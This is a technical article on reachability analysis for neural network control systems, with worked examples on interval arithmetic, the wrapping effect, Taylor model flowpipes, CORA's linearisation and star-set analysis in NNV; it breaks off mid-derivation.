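# Reachability analysis algorithms for neural network control systems

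## The feedback loop and what a reachable set proves

A neural network control system consists of a physical process, called the plant, and a trained neural network that steers it. The plant may be a car, an aircraft or a pendulum on a cart. The network reads the plant's state (positions, speeds, angles) and computes the control input, such as an acceleration or a torque. Reachability analysis can prove that this feedback loop is safe by computing a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can enter from a given set of starting states. If that set contains no unsafe state, the loop cannot reach one from any of those starting states.

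These systems have several names, including neural feedback loops and neural feedback systems. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) lists two ways to verify them besides reachability analysis. One samples trajectories, and the other searches for a certificate, a function of the state whose values prove that the system cannot enter the unsafe region. Reachability analysis applies to a broad class of systems and gives formal guarantees, but the computation it requires grows steeply with the number of state variables.

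### The sampled loop

The plant follows a differential equation x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x lists the n state variables and u the m control inputs. In adaptive cruise control, a standard test problem, x contains the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, and u is the acceleration that the controller commands for the rear car. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, includes this problem. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the competition's latest results.

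The controller reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, where δ is the control period (0.1 s for the cruise controller). At each reading, the network N computes u_k = N(x(kδ)), and the actuator holds this input constant until the next reading. Within one period the plant therefore runs without feedback, as an ordinary differential equation with a fixed parameter u_k. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds a module before the network to prepare the sensor readings, for instance by computing a relative distance, and another after it to keep the output within the actuator's range. It also requires f to be locally Lipschitz continuous (nearby states have similar rates of change), which ensures that each initial state has only one trajectory.

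Some authors replace the differential equation with the discrete-time update x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, u_k)Δt, while others let the network act continuously. These choices change the system, and a proof covers only the modelled loop. In the 2026 competition, three tools verified a pendulum controller under sampled control, while a fourth, immrax, treated the same controller as continuous feedback and found a run that violates the specification.

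The network itself is feedforward: data pass through a sequence of layers and never return to an earlier one. Each neuron computes σ(c₁y₁ + … + c_m y_m + b) from the previous layer's outputs y₁, …, y_m, where training has fixed the weights c_i and the bias b, and σ is the activation function. Three activation functions dominate:

- ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which cuts off negative values;
- the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1;
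- tanh(y), a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1.

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. It divides the state space into finitely many regions with flat faces, and on each region the output is a linear function plus a constant. Sigmoid and tanh networks are not piecewise affine and need other methods. The competition's controllers are small by machine learning standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

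### Specifications and verdicts

A safety specification defines states that the plant must avoid. In the cruise control problem, the front car suddenly slows down, and for the next 5 s (fifty control periods) the gap between the cars must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the rear car's speed. A reach specification defines a goal that the plant must reach. For example, the unicycle, a simple car model, must enter a small box around the origin within 10 s.

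*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines safety and reach properties formally. Let X_t be the set of states that trajectories from the initial set X_0 occupy at time t. Safety requires X_t to be disjoint from the unsafe set at every t up to the horizon. The reach property requires each trajectory to enter the goal set at some time, which may differ between trajectories. Tools usually check a stronger condition, that the whole enclosure of X_t lies inside the goal set at a single time t. A controller can therefore satisfy the reach property and still fail the check.

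Simulation alone cannot prove that a controller is safe, because each run follows one initial state and the initial set contains infinitely many. Testing ten values of each of the six uncertain coordinates in the competition's quadrotor problem already takes a million runs, and even if all of them are safe, the states between the samples remain untested. CROWN-Reach, one of the competing tools, found a violation by a double-pendulum controller in a run from (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3), one of the sixteen corners of the initial box [1.0, 1.3]⁴, which tests limited to the middle of the box could have missed. Simulations can prove safety when combined with a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can drift apart, but computing such a bound is already a form of reachability analysis.

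A single run that violates a specification is enough to refute it. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates falsification, the search for one counterexample, from verification. However, a violation found in simulation may not be real, because numerical integration makes small errors. The tool CORA first simulates random runs and, when one violates the specification, repeats that run with reachability analysis. If the computed set enclosing the run lies entirely in the unsafe region at some moment, the violation is real.

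An over-approximation is a computed set X̂_t that contains X_t and possibly other states. It supports only one conclusion about the full initial set. If X̂_t contains no unsafe states at any time, the loop is safe and the verdict is "verified". Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", because the unsafe states in X̂_t may be ones that no trajectory reaches. In the competition's spacecraft docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the set it computes grows too large to prove safety, so the problem remains open.

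In *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) proposed a different approach for systems that switch between several differential equations. Their procedure always returns either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". The latter means that the system would violate the specification under some perturbation of its equations no larger than a chosen tolerance δ (unrelated to the control period). They argue that engineers should treat such a system as unsafe anyway, since real plants never match their equations exactly. An "unknown" from an over-approximating tool is less informative because it doesn't bound how close the system is to a violation.

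### Why tools do not compute the exact set

Knowing the exact reachable set would settle every specification, but no algorithm can answer every question about that set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, using a plant that only copies the control input into the next state. The network simulates a two-counter machine, which is a program with two whole-number counters and instructions that add one, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The program's state consists of three numbers, the current line and the two counter values. For each line, a small group of neurons outputs 1 when the program is at that line and 0 otherwise, and this signal switches on the neurons that carry out the instruction. Each pass around the feedback loop therefore runs one step of the program.

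No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever reaches its STOP line, so no algorithm can decide for every loop whether it ever reaches the states with that line number. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state are enough for the construction.

The proof depends on the system running for an unlimited time. Over a fixed number of steps, a ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, an algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly, although the number of pieces may multiply at every step. This method does not extend to nonlinear plants. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that safety over a given horizon is undecidable for nonlinear dynamics, whatever the controller, so it instead seeks any superset of the reachable states that contains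 no error states. Even the network alone can be hard to analyze. *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability is decidable for a network with one hidden layer, and for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about the exponential function, is true.

### The generic algorithm

Most tools share one scheme, which Wang and colleagues set out for sampled loops. It alternates between the network and the plant.

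1. Set X̂_0 equal to the initial set X_0, and k to 0.
2. Compute a set U_k that contains N(x) for every x in X̂_k.
3. Compute a flowpipe F_k, a chain of sets that together enclose all plant trajectories over one control period, for every starting state in X̂_k and every constant input in U_k.
4. Enclose the states at the end of the period in a set X̂_{k+1}, raise k by one, and return to step 2 until k reaches the horizon.

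The result is the union of the flowpipes. Step 2 is a problem in neural network verification, and step 3 is a problem in the analysis of differential equations. Tools for both existed before anyone combined them. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) introduced this alternation and reported no known earlier method for the closed loop. In discrete time, a tool can also merge the two steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, N(x)) as one computation, bounds its output over X̂_k, and repeats.

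A short induction shows that the scheme is sound, meaning that the computed sets never omit a state reachable within the horizon. Any trajectory that starts in X_0 has its state in X̂_0 at time 0. If its state lies in X̂_k at time kδ, then the network's output for that state lies in U_k by step 2, the trajectory stays inside F_k for the whole period by step 3, and it ends in X̂_{k+1} by step 4. The safety check must cover the flowpipes F_k as well as the sets X̂_k, since a trajectory could enter and leave an unsafe region between two readings.

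The induction requires only that the true input lie somewhere in U_k. It doesn't track which input belongs to which state. This makes the proof easy to reuse with almost any pair of tools, but it also means the enclosures can become too large to be useful.

### The halving loop

A loop with one state variable shows how large. The plant is x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.5u_k, in discrete time, and the controller is a network with two hidden neurons:

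u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

For x ≥ 0 the first term is zero and the second is x, so u = −x. For x < 0 the first term is −x and the second is zero, so again u = −x. The closed loop is therefore x_{k+1} = x_k − 0.5x_k = 0.5x_k, so the exact next set from the initial set [−1, 1] is [−0.5, 0.5].

The simplest way to run the generic algorithm is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by an interval and each operation by a rule for intervals. The rules needed here are

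[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

and multiplication by a positive number, which scales both ends. For x in [−1, 1] each hidden neuron outputs a value in [0, 1], so u lies in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This is the exact output range of the controller. The plant step then gives

[−1, 1] + 0.5·[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5].

The enclosure has grown by half while the true set has shrunk by half. Each further step repeats both factors.

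| Step | True reachable set | Enclosure from ranges alone | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | 3 |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] | 9 |
| 3 | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−3.375, 3.375] | 27 |
| 10 | about ±0.001 | about ±57.7 | 59,049 |

Suppose the specification forbids |x| ≥ 2. No trajectory leaves [−1, 1], but from step 2 onward the enclosure overlaps the forbidden states, so the verdict is "unknown".

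The error enters when the plant step combines the ranges of x and u. A better network verifier would not help, because the range [−1, 1] for u is already exact. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 1 together, but the network outputs 1 only when x = −1. Bounding the state and the input separately discards this dependency. If the analysis keeps u = −x as an expression and substitutes it before taking ranges, it obtains x + 0.5·(−x) = 0.5x and the exact set [−0.5, 0.5].

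Losing the link between state and input is especially harmful in a feedback system. A stabilising controller pushes against the current state, but an analysis that pairs every state with every input includes pairs where the controller pushes the wrong way. Wang and colleagues report that early methods combining interval bounds for the network with a reachability tool for the plant gave large errors, which they attribute mainly to the missing interaction between controller and plant.

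The same arithmetic also inflates the bounds for systems without a network. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies iterations x_{n+1} = Ax_n + b, where A is a matrix. The exact iterates converge if the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. The widths of the interval enclosures, however, depend on |A|, the matrix with every minus sign removed. In the halving loop, the corresponding factors are 1 − 0.5 for the exact values and 1 + 0.5 for the widths. Revol's example is a small digital filter in which each value is 1.8 times the last one minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. The spectral radius of A is about 0.95 and that of |A| about 2.21. The filter's output settles near 14, while the width of its interval enclosure passes 100 by step 10 and 10³³ by step 100.

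### The wrapping effect

Revol classifies the filter's divergence as a case of the wrapping effect, the growth that comes from repeatedly fitting a simple shape around a set of a different shape. Ramon Moore's classic illustration is a rotating square. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, work it out for the equations x′ = y, y′ = −x, which rotate the plane around the origin. The initial set is a square of width 0.1, and the true reachable set at every moment is a tilted square of the same size.

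If each step of a system rotates a square set of states by 45°, an analysis that stores sets as boxes with sides parallel to the axes has to enclose the tilted square in an upright box. Rotating a box by an angle θ and enclosing it again multiplies its width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 for 45°. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no trajectory occupies, and encloses it in a larger one. After eight steps, a square that started 0.1 wide is back in its original position with the same width, but its enclosure is 0.1·(√2)⁸ = 1.6 wide.

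Taking smaller steps increases the total growth. If the revolution is split into n equal turns, with n at least 4, the total growth is (cos(2π/n) + sin(2π/n))ⁿ. That is 16 for n = 8 and about 72 for n = 16, and it approaches e^(2π), roughly 535, as n increases. The usual remedy is to store the set in a coordinate frame that turns with it. Zhang and Yap cover the set with many small boxes. They need 85 boxes at every eighth of a turn when the calculation uses such a frame, but the number keeps rising without it.

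A turning frame does not help with sets that bend. Zhang and Yap repeat an older example in which x stays constant and y′ = x². The initial set is the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which after one time unit becomes the arc of the parabola y = x² between x = −1 and x = 1. Any convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) that covers the arc must also contain (0, 1), the point midway between the arc's ends. No reachable state comes within 0.6 of that point. This error appears after a single step even if the analysis solves the differential equation exactly, and only a curved shape or several shapes together can avoid it.

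Neural network control systems both rotate and bend their reachable sets. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, reports these sets as boxes. Its developers suspect that wrapping is why CORA does better on the unicycle and on a robot navigation problem, where the set rotates as the vehicle's heading changes.

### Enclosing a range or enclosing a function

Since both kinds of error come from lost relations between quantities, methods differ most in which relations they keep. Wang and colleagues divide them into two groups. Range methods compute, for each time, a set that contains the reachable states. Functional methods enclose the state as a function of the initial state. They produce a polynomial p and an interval I such that

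x(t) ∈ p(x_0, t) + I for every x_0 in X_0

over the time interval in question. Such a pair is called a Taylor model.

For the halving loop, the functional enclosure after k steps is 0.5ᵏ·x_0 with I = [0, 0], which is exact. For the rotating square, it is the rotation applied to x_0, and no wrapping builds up because the analysis computes a box only when the range at a particular time is needed. Unlike a list of ranges, a functional enclosure also shows which initial states lead where. If part of the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the analyst can substitute a smaller piece of X_0 into the same formula.

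The drawback is the size of the polynomials. A general polynomial of degree 3 in twelve variables, the number of state variables in the quadrotor problem, has 455 terms, and the analysis needs one polynomial for each state variable. Range methods need less computation, and developers can build them from existing tools already proved sound. Wang and colleagues find that range methods work well on simple problems but tend to accumulate large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large.

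Tracking the initial state across periods requires more than keeping x and u linked within one period. A method that substitutes u = −x inside each step of the halving loop and stores only the resulting interval is a range method. It still computes [−0.5, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.25] and so on without error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) preserves linear dependencies between plant and controller by giving both sets the same symbolic variables. The classifications can overlap, as they do for CORA. Wang and colleagues count it among the range methods because the variables in its sets are not the initial states, while Akinwande and colleagues group it with the tools that analyse network and plant jointly.

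CLIPPER implements both approaches. Its concrete mode encloses the set in a box after every step, which discards all relations between coordinates and between times. Its symbolic mode carries bounds from step to step as linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues use the concrete mode by default and apply the symbolic mode only at the times when the specification check fails.

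## Enclosing the plant's motion over one control period

The input stays constant between readings, so computing the plant's part of each step means solving a differential equation for many starting states and inputs at once. Linear equations have a formula for the solution, but for most nonlinear ones, tools have to construct an approximation and prove a bound on its error.

### Linear plants

A linear plant has the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. For a constant input the solution is

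x(t) = e^(At) x(0) + (∫₀ᵗ e^(As) ds) B u,

where the matrix exponential e^(At) is the sum I + At + (At)²/2 + (At)³/6 + … and I is the identity matrix. At the end of the period this becomes x_{k+1} = Φx_k + Γu_k, with two matrices Φ and Γ that a tool computes once and reuses at every step. The plant x′ = u, read every 0.5 s, has Φ = 1 and Γ = 0.5, which makes it the plant of the halving loop.

At the sampling instants, an analysis only has to multiply sets by matrices and add the results. Zonotopes suit these operations well. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of generator vectors, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by a matrix just means multiplying the centre and each generator. The result is exact if one zonotope describes x and u together. With separate zonotopes for x and u, the sum Φx + Γu pairs every state with every input, which causes the same error as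 in the halving loop.

A computer has to cut off the exponential series. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) bounds the missing terms by evaluating the first omitted one over a rough enclosure of all states during the step. To find one, a tool can guess a box R and check that it contains X + [0, h]·f(R), where X is the starting set, h the step length and f the right-hand side of the equation. If it does, no trajectory from X can leave R within the step.

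The safety check must also cover the states between readings. Over a step of length δ, each coordinate of a trajectory departs from the straight line between its start and end values by at most δ²/8 times the largest size of its second derivative. A tool can therefore take the convex hull of the sets at both ends, which is the smallest convex set containing them, and enlarge it by that amount. For a point moving 45° around a circle of radius 1, the bound is 0.077 and the actual deviation is 0.076. Halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter. The enlargement doesn't accumulate, because the next period starts from the unenlarged set at the sampling instant.

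Linear methods can therefore handle systems much larger than the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. The linear category of the 2026 competition, described by Althoff and colleagues, includes a clamped-beam model with 200 to 2,000 dimensions.

### Taylor model arithmetic

For nonlinear plants, JuliaReach and the flowpipe library Flow* enclose the solution in Taylor models p + I, where I is called the remainder. Each model is valid over a stated domain of its variables. Tools need rules for calculating with such pairs:

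(p₁ + I₁) + (p₂ + I₂) = (p₁ + p₂) + (I₁ + I₂),
(p₁ + I₁)·(p₂ + I₂) ⊆ p₁p₂ + (p₁I₂ + p₂I₁ + I₁I₂).

Replacing p₁ and p₂ in the second rule's bracket with their ranges turns the bracket into an interval. Multiplication also raises the polynomial degree, so the tool removes terms above a chosen order, bounds their range over the domain, and adds that range to the remainder.

Neher and colleagues multiply second-order models of eˣ and cos x for x between −ln 2 and ln 2 (about ±0.69):

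eˣ ∈ 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112],
cos x ∈ 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010].

The polynomials multiply to 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4. The last two terms exceed the order, so they go into the remainder, and the result is 1 + x + [−0.295, 0.485]. Polynomial terms cancel exactly, as in x + 0.5·(−x) from the halving loop, and only the small leftovers go through interval arithmetic.

Composition substitutes one model into another. The result is guaranteed to be an enclosure only if the inner model's range lies inside the outer model's domain. For example, substituting the cosine model into the exponential one to enclose e^(cos x) gives [2.339, 2.662] at x = 0, which misses the true value e ≈ 2.718. This happens because the cosine reaches 1, and the exponential model holds only up to 0.69. Computing the exponential model's remainder over the larger domain [−1, 1] fixes the enclosure but makes the remainder about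 three times as wide.

### One flowpipe step

A solver may divide the control period into several shorter steps of length h. The method for each step rewrites the differential equation as an integral equation. The Picard operator takes any candidate trajectory g and returns x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s), u) ds. The true trajectory is the one function that the operator leaves unchanged. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, summarise the procedure that Flow* established:

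1. Start from the constant candidate x₀ and apply the Picard operator repeatedly, cutting off high-order terms. The result is a polynomial p in x₀ and t.
2. Guess a remainder interval I.
3. Apply the operator to p + I and subtract p. If the result lies inside I, the guess is valid. If it doesn't, enlarge I and repeat the check.
4. Apply the operator again to tighten the valid remainder.
5. Set t = h. This leaves a polynomial in x₀ plus an interval, from which the next step starts.

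Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, explain why the containment check is enough. If the operator maps every continuous function within the band p + I back into the band, then by Schauder's fixed point theorem the band contains a function that the operator leaves unchanged, and that function must be the true trajectory. The guess in step 2 therefore needs no separate justification.

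They work through a step for x′ = x². The same calculation for x′ = −x² + u, with x₀ in [0.8, 1], a period of 0.1 and the controller of the halving loop, u = −x₀, runs as follows. One application of the operator gives p = x₀ + ct, where c = u − x₀² lies between −2 and −1.44. Let e stand for the unknown error, a function of time with values in I. Applying the operator to p + e and subtracting p leaves

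−x₀ct² − c²t³/3 − ∫₀ᵗ (2pe + e²) ds.

The first two terms lie in [−0.0014, 0.02] during the step, and p stays in [0.6, 1]. With the guess I = [−0.01, 0.01], the whole expression lies in [−0.0035, 0.022], which sticks out at the top, so the check fails. The guess [−0.03, 0.03] gives [−0.0075, 0.026] and passes. Another application narrows the remainder to [−0.0067, 0.0215]. At t = 0.1 the enclosure is

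x(0.1) ∈ 0.9x₀ − 0.1x₀² + [−0.0067, 0.0215],

whose range is [0.649, 0.822]. The exact set is [0.666, 0.818]. Most of the excess comes from stopping at the first power of t. Keeping the term −x₀ct² in the polynomial cuts the remainder to [−0.0031, 0.0011].

### Keeping the input tied to the state

The example relied on writing u as −x₀ throughout the period. A solver can do this by treating the input as an extra state variable with zero derivative:

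x′ = f(x, u), u′ = 0.

The starting value of u is the enclosure returned by the network analysis, expressed in the same variables as x. The solver then propagates x and u together through the step, and the coefficients of the polynomial preserve the dependency between them. At the next reading, the tool replaces u with the network's new output. Shen and Chou use this construction in DiffReach, which keeps the linear part of the dependency from one period to the next.

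If the network analysis returns only the range [−1, −0.8] for u, the same remainder passes the check, but the enclosure at t = 0.1 grows to [0.629, 0.842]. Its width increases from 0.172 to 0.212, while the true width is 0.151.

JuliaReach also represents disturbances, including the small error in the unicycle's acceleration, as variables with zero derivative. This is exact for a held input but adds an assumption for a disturbance, because the resulting proof covers only disturbances that stay constant for as long as the variable does.

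### CORA's local linearisation

CORA instead applies its methods for linear systems to nonlinear plants. Its conservative linearisation replaces f by its tangent at a point near the set and treats the difference as an unknown but bounded disturbance w. The size of w depends on which states the plant visits, and these depend on w. CORA handles this circular dependence much as a Taylor model solver does, by assuming a bound, computing the reachable set, and checking that the linearisation error over that set stays within the bound.

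In the example, the tangent to −x² at x = 0.8 turns the equation into

x′ = −1.6x + 0.64 + u + w, with w = −(x − 0.8)².

The plant moves at a speed of at most 2, so within 0.1 s it stays in [0.6, 1], and w lies in [−0.04, 0]. The exponential formula with u = −x₀ then gives

x(0.1) ∈ 0.760x₀ + 0.059 + [−0.0037, 0],

up to rounding of the coefficients.

| Enclosure of x(0.1) | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
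| Exact set | [0.666, 0.818] | 0.151 |
| Taylor model, first order in time, u as a separate range | [0.629, 0.842] | 0.212 |
| Taylor model, first order in time, u = −x₀ | [0.649, 0.822] | 0.172 |
| Taylor model, second order in time, u = −x₀ | [0.664, 0.822] | 0.157 |
| Linearisation, u = −x₀ | [0.663, 0.819] | 0.156 |

Linearisation is accurate here because the matrix exponential handles time exactly and the set is small. Its error grows with the square of the distance from the tangent point, so a set that reaches twice as far makes w four times as large. When w is too large, CORA can split the set or shorten the step, though a shorter step reduces only the part of the distance due to motion. It can also use polynomialisation, which keeps the quadratic terms of f and bounds only the cubic error. The resulting sets are curved, so CORA stores them as polynomial zonotopes, whose generators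 can be multiplied by products of factors. NNV, a tool that represents sets by linear constraints, uses CORA for nonlinear continuous plants.

### JuliaReach's TMJets

JuliaReach's plant solver, TMJets, also validates its steps with the Picard operator but obtains its polynomial differently. According to Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025) in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, the solver first computes, without any guarantee, a Taylor series in time whose coefficients are polynomials in small deviations from a central initial state. It uses the series' last two coefficients to choose the length of the step it attempts. It then integrates again with interval coefficients to get a candidate remainder for the containment check. If the check fails, the solver enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

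Users control three settings. The absolute tolerance, abstol, governs the step length, and smaller values force shorter steps. The time order, orderT, is the polynomial's degree in t, and the space order, orderQ, is its degree in the initial deviations. For the 2026 neural network benchmarks, Sasaki and colleagues list abstol values from 10⁻⁹ to 0.5, an orderT of 3 or 5, and an orderQ of 1 throughout. In these runs, JuliaReach therefore keeps only linear dependence on the initial state and puts any curvature into the remainder. This keeps the polynomials short, but it also helps explain why several problems require splitting the initial set.

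Geretti and colleagues tested the solvers of JuliaReach and CORA without a neural network, using Robertson's chemical reaction, a stiff system (one that mixes very fast and very slow changes). They required the computed width of the total concentration to be below 10⁻⁵ after 40 time units. On the mildest version, JuliaReach took 69 s and 5,895 steps, and CORA took 138 s and 16,501 steps. On the stiffest, JuliaReach took 3,810 s and CORA 321 s. However, JuliaReach's result was far more precise, with a final width of 7.6·10⁻¹¹ compared with CORA's 8.3·10⁻⁶.

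### Remainder growth and preconditioning

A Taylor model's polynomial loses little accuracy from step to step, but its remainder is still a box and suffers from the wrapping effect. When Neher and colleagues follow the system u′ = v, v′ = u² (here u is a state) for two steps of 0.1, the remainder for u grows from about [−0.00005, 0.00008] to [−0.00011, 0.00017]. In this simple scheme the remainders' widths never shrink, and they often grow exponentially until the method breaks down.

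Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz, who introduced Taylor models for differential equations, proposed two remedies. One, shrink wrapping, absorbs the remainder into the polynomial by slightly enlarging its coefficients, so that the next step starts without an interval part. This method requires inverting the matrix of linear coefficients, and fails when the set has become so flat that the matrix is nearly singular. Bünger (2017) found a flaw in the original theorem and corrected it in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*.

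Preconditioning avoids the flattening by splitting the enclosure into two Taylor models, applied one after the other. The right model maps the initial set to intermediate coordinates z, and the left model maps z to the current state. Only the left model is used in the next integration step, so the solver can choose coordinates that suit that step. In the QR variant, named after a standard matrix factorisation, the new axes are perpendicular and follow the set's longest directions. For the rotating square, this means applying the turning coordinate frame to the remainder box. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews this variant and others that use slanted or curved coordinates.

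Flow* stores its flowpipes as such pairs, so finding where the plant is takes an extra step. *Technical Report* (2020), on monitoring temporal-logic properties, points out that even plotting a flowpipe or checking safety first requires composing each pair symbolically, which can be computationally demanding.

### Errors in the solvers themselves

All these guarantees assume that the software carries out the containment check correctly. Qian and Platzer wrote an independent checker in the proof language Lean and gave it 17 computations on standard problems without neural networks. It accepted all eight from Ariadne, a library that also uses Taylor models, and rejected all four from Flow* and all five from JuliaReach. In eight of the nine rejected computations, the first step failed the containment condition.

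A failed check does not prove that an enclosure is wrong, but Qian and Platzer also found one wrong enclosure from each tool, using x′ = x². From x(0) = 1, the exact solution at t = 1/8 is 8/7, and the solver behind JuliaReach returned an upper bound about 1.8·10⁻⁶ too low. Flow* missed a true state by about 1.3·10⁻⁷ and reported that a safety specification held even though this trajectory violates it. Errors this small matter only when an enclosure barely clears the unsafe set, but errors in other cases could be larger. The finding matters for neural network control because CROWN-Reach computes its plant flowpipes with Flow*.

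## Star sets for controllers with ReLU neurons

A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, so a tool can compute the exact set of control inputs if it can store and transform polyhedra efficiently. NNV (Neural Network Verification), a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets for this purpose. Stars can also preserve the dependency between state and control input, which a tool loses if it stores a separate range for each.

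### Polyhedra as stars

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m, and a predicate, which is a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α₁, …, α_m. It represents all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m with Cα ≤ d.

The coefficients are the star's predicate variables. If the inequalities only confine each coefficient to [−1, 1], the star is a zonotope. With further inequalities, a star can represent any bounded polyhedron, as can the closely related constrained zonotope. In the halving loop, the initial set [−1, 1] is the star with centre 0, basis vector 1 and predicate −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, so x = α.

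Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the two set operations that a ReLU network requires to matrix products:

- The affine map y = Wx + b turns the centre into Wc + b and each basis vector v_i into Wv_i. The predicate stays the same.
- Intersection with the half-space Hx ≤ g leaves the centre and basis vectors unchanged. It adds the inequality HVα ≤ g − Hc to the predicate, where V is the matrix with columns v₁, …, v_m.

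An older method in NNV works with polyhedra directly. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) say in *NNV* that it is slow because affine maps of polyhedra take a lot of computation and because it repeatedly converts between describing a polyhedron by its faces and by its corners. The description by corners can be much longer, since a box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners.

Finding the range of a single coordinate takes more work, because the tool has to minimise and maximise c_i + (row i of V)·α subject to Cα ≤ d. Each is a linear program, a problem that optimises a linear expression under linear inequalities. Solvers handle one quickly, but an analysis may need two for every neuron in every star at every control step.

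### Exact analysis by splitting

The exact algorithm goes through the network layer by layer, and through each layer neuron by neuron.

1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to the star as an affine map. Coordinate i is now the input z_i of neuron i.
2. Find the smallest and largest values of z_i, l and r, by linear programming.
3. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes its input on, so leave the star unchanged. If r ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0, so set coordinate i of the centre and of every basis vector to zero.
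4. If l < 0 < r, the neuron is unstable. Cut the star into a part with z_i ≥ 0 and a part with z_i ≤ 0, treat each part as in step 3, and continue with both.

In the halving loop, the two neurons receive z₁ = −α and z₂ = α, and both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Splitting at the first neuron gives one star with α in [−1, 0], where the neuron outputs −α, and one with α in [0, 1], where it outputs 0. The second neuron needs no split because its input is never positive on the first star, where it outputs 0, and never negative on the second, where it outputs α. The control input is −α on both stars, so the plant step gives α + 0.5·(−α) = 0.5α. The next states form the stars [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], whose union is the exact set. Later steps need no further splits, since neither star contains states of both signs.

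In general, v unstable neurons can produce 2^v stars. The halving loop needs two instead of four because the first split settles the sign of the second neuron's input. Larger analyses remain feasible for the same reason. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test set, choose advisories for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each has 300 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ stars, or about 10⁹⁰. On one safety property, Tran and colleagues counted 88 to 70,631 stars per network, in runs that took 1.8 to 399 s on four cores. The counts are this low partly because the networks have only five inputs. Fifty neurons in the first layer can cut a five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations of signs.

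Exact stars can also be used to find every input that causes a violation. The predicate of an output star is still written in the original variables, so adding the unsafe condition to it leaves exactly the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. If x ≥ 0.4 were unsafe after one step of the halving loop, the condition 0.5α ≥ 0.4 would leave the initial states [0.8, 1]. On one ACAS Xu network that violates a property, Tran and colleagues found that 60 of the 421 output stars reached the unsafe region. Constructing the complete set of inputs that cause the violation from those 60 stars took about a second.

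*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies the splitting procedure to piecewise linear activation functions other than ReLU.

### The triangle relaxation

The over-approximate algorithm never splits a star. For each unstable neuron, it introduces a new predicate variable β for the neuron's output and encloses the bent graph of ReLU over [l, r] in a triangle:

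β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, β ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l).

The first two inequalities come from the two branches of ReLU, and the third from the straight line between the ends of the graph. Each layer then yields a single star. A network with N neurons adds at most N variables and 3N inequalities to the predicate, so the linear programs get larger from layer to layer, but their number does not grow exponentially.

For the halving loop, l = −1 and r = 1 at both neurons, and the constraints are

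β₁ ≥ 0, β₁ ≥ −α, β₁ ≤ (1 − α)/2,
β₂ ≥ 0, β₂ ≥ α, β₂ ≤ (1 + α)/2,

together with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The control input is β₁ − β₂, so the next state is α + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂. Its upper bound is the solution of a linear program with three variables. Using the upper bound on β₁ and the inequality β₂ ≥ α gives

α + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂ ≤ α + (1 − α)/4 − α/2 = 0.25 + 0.25α ≤ 0.5.

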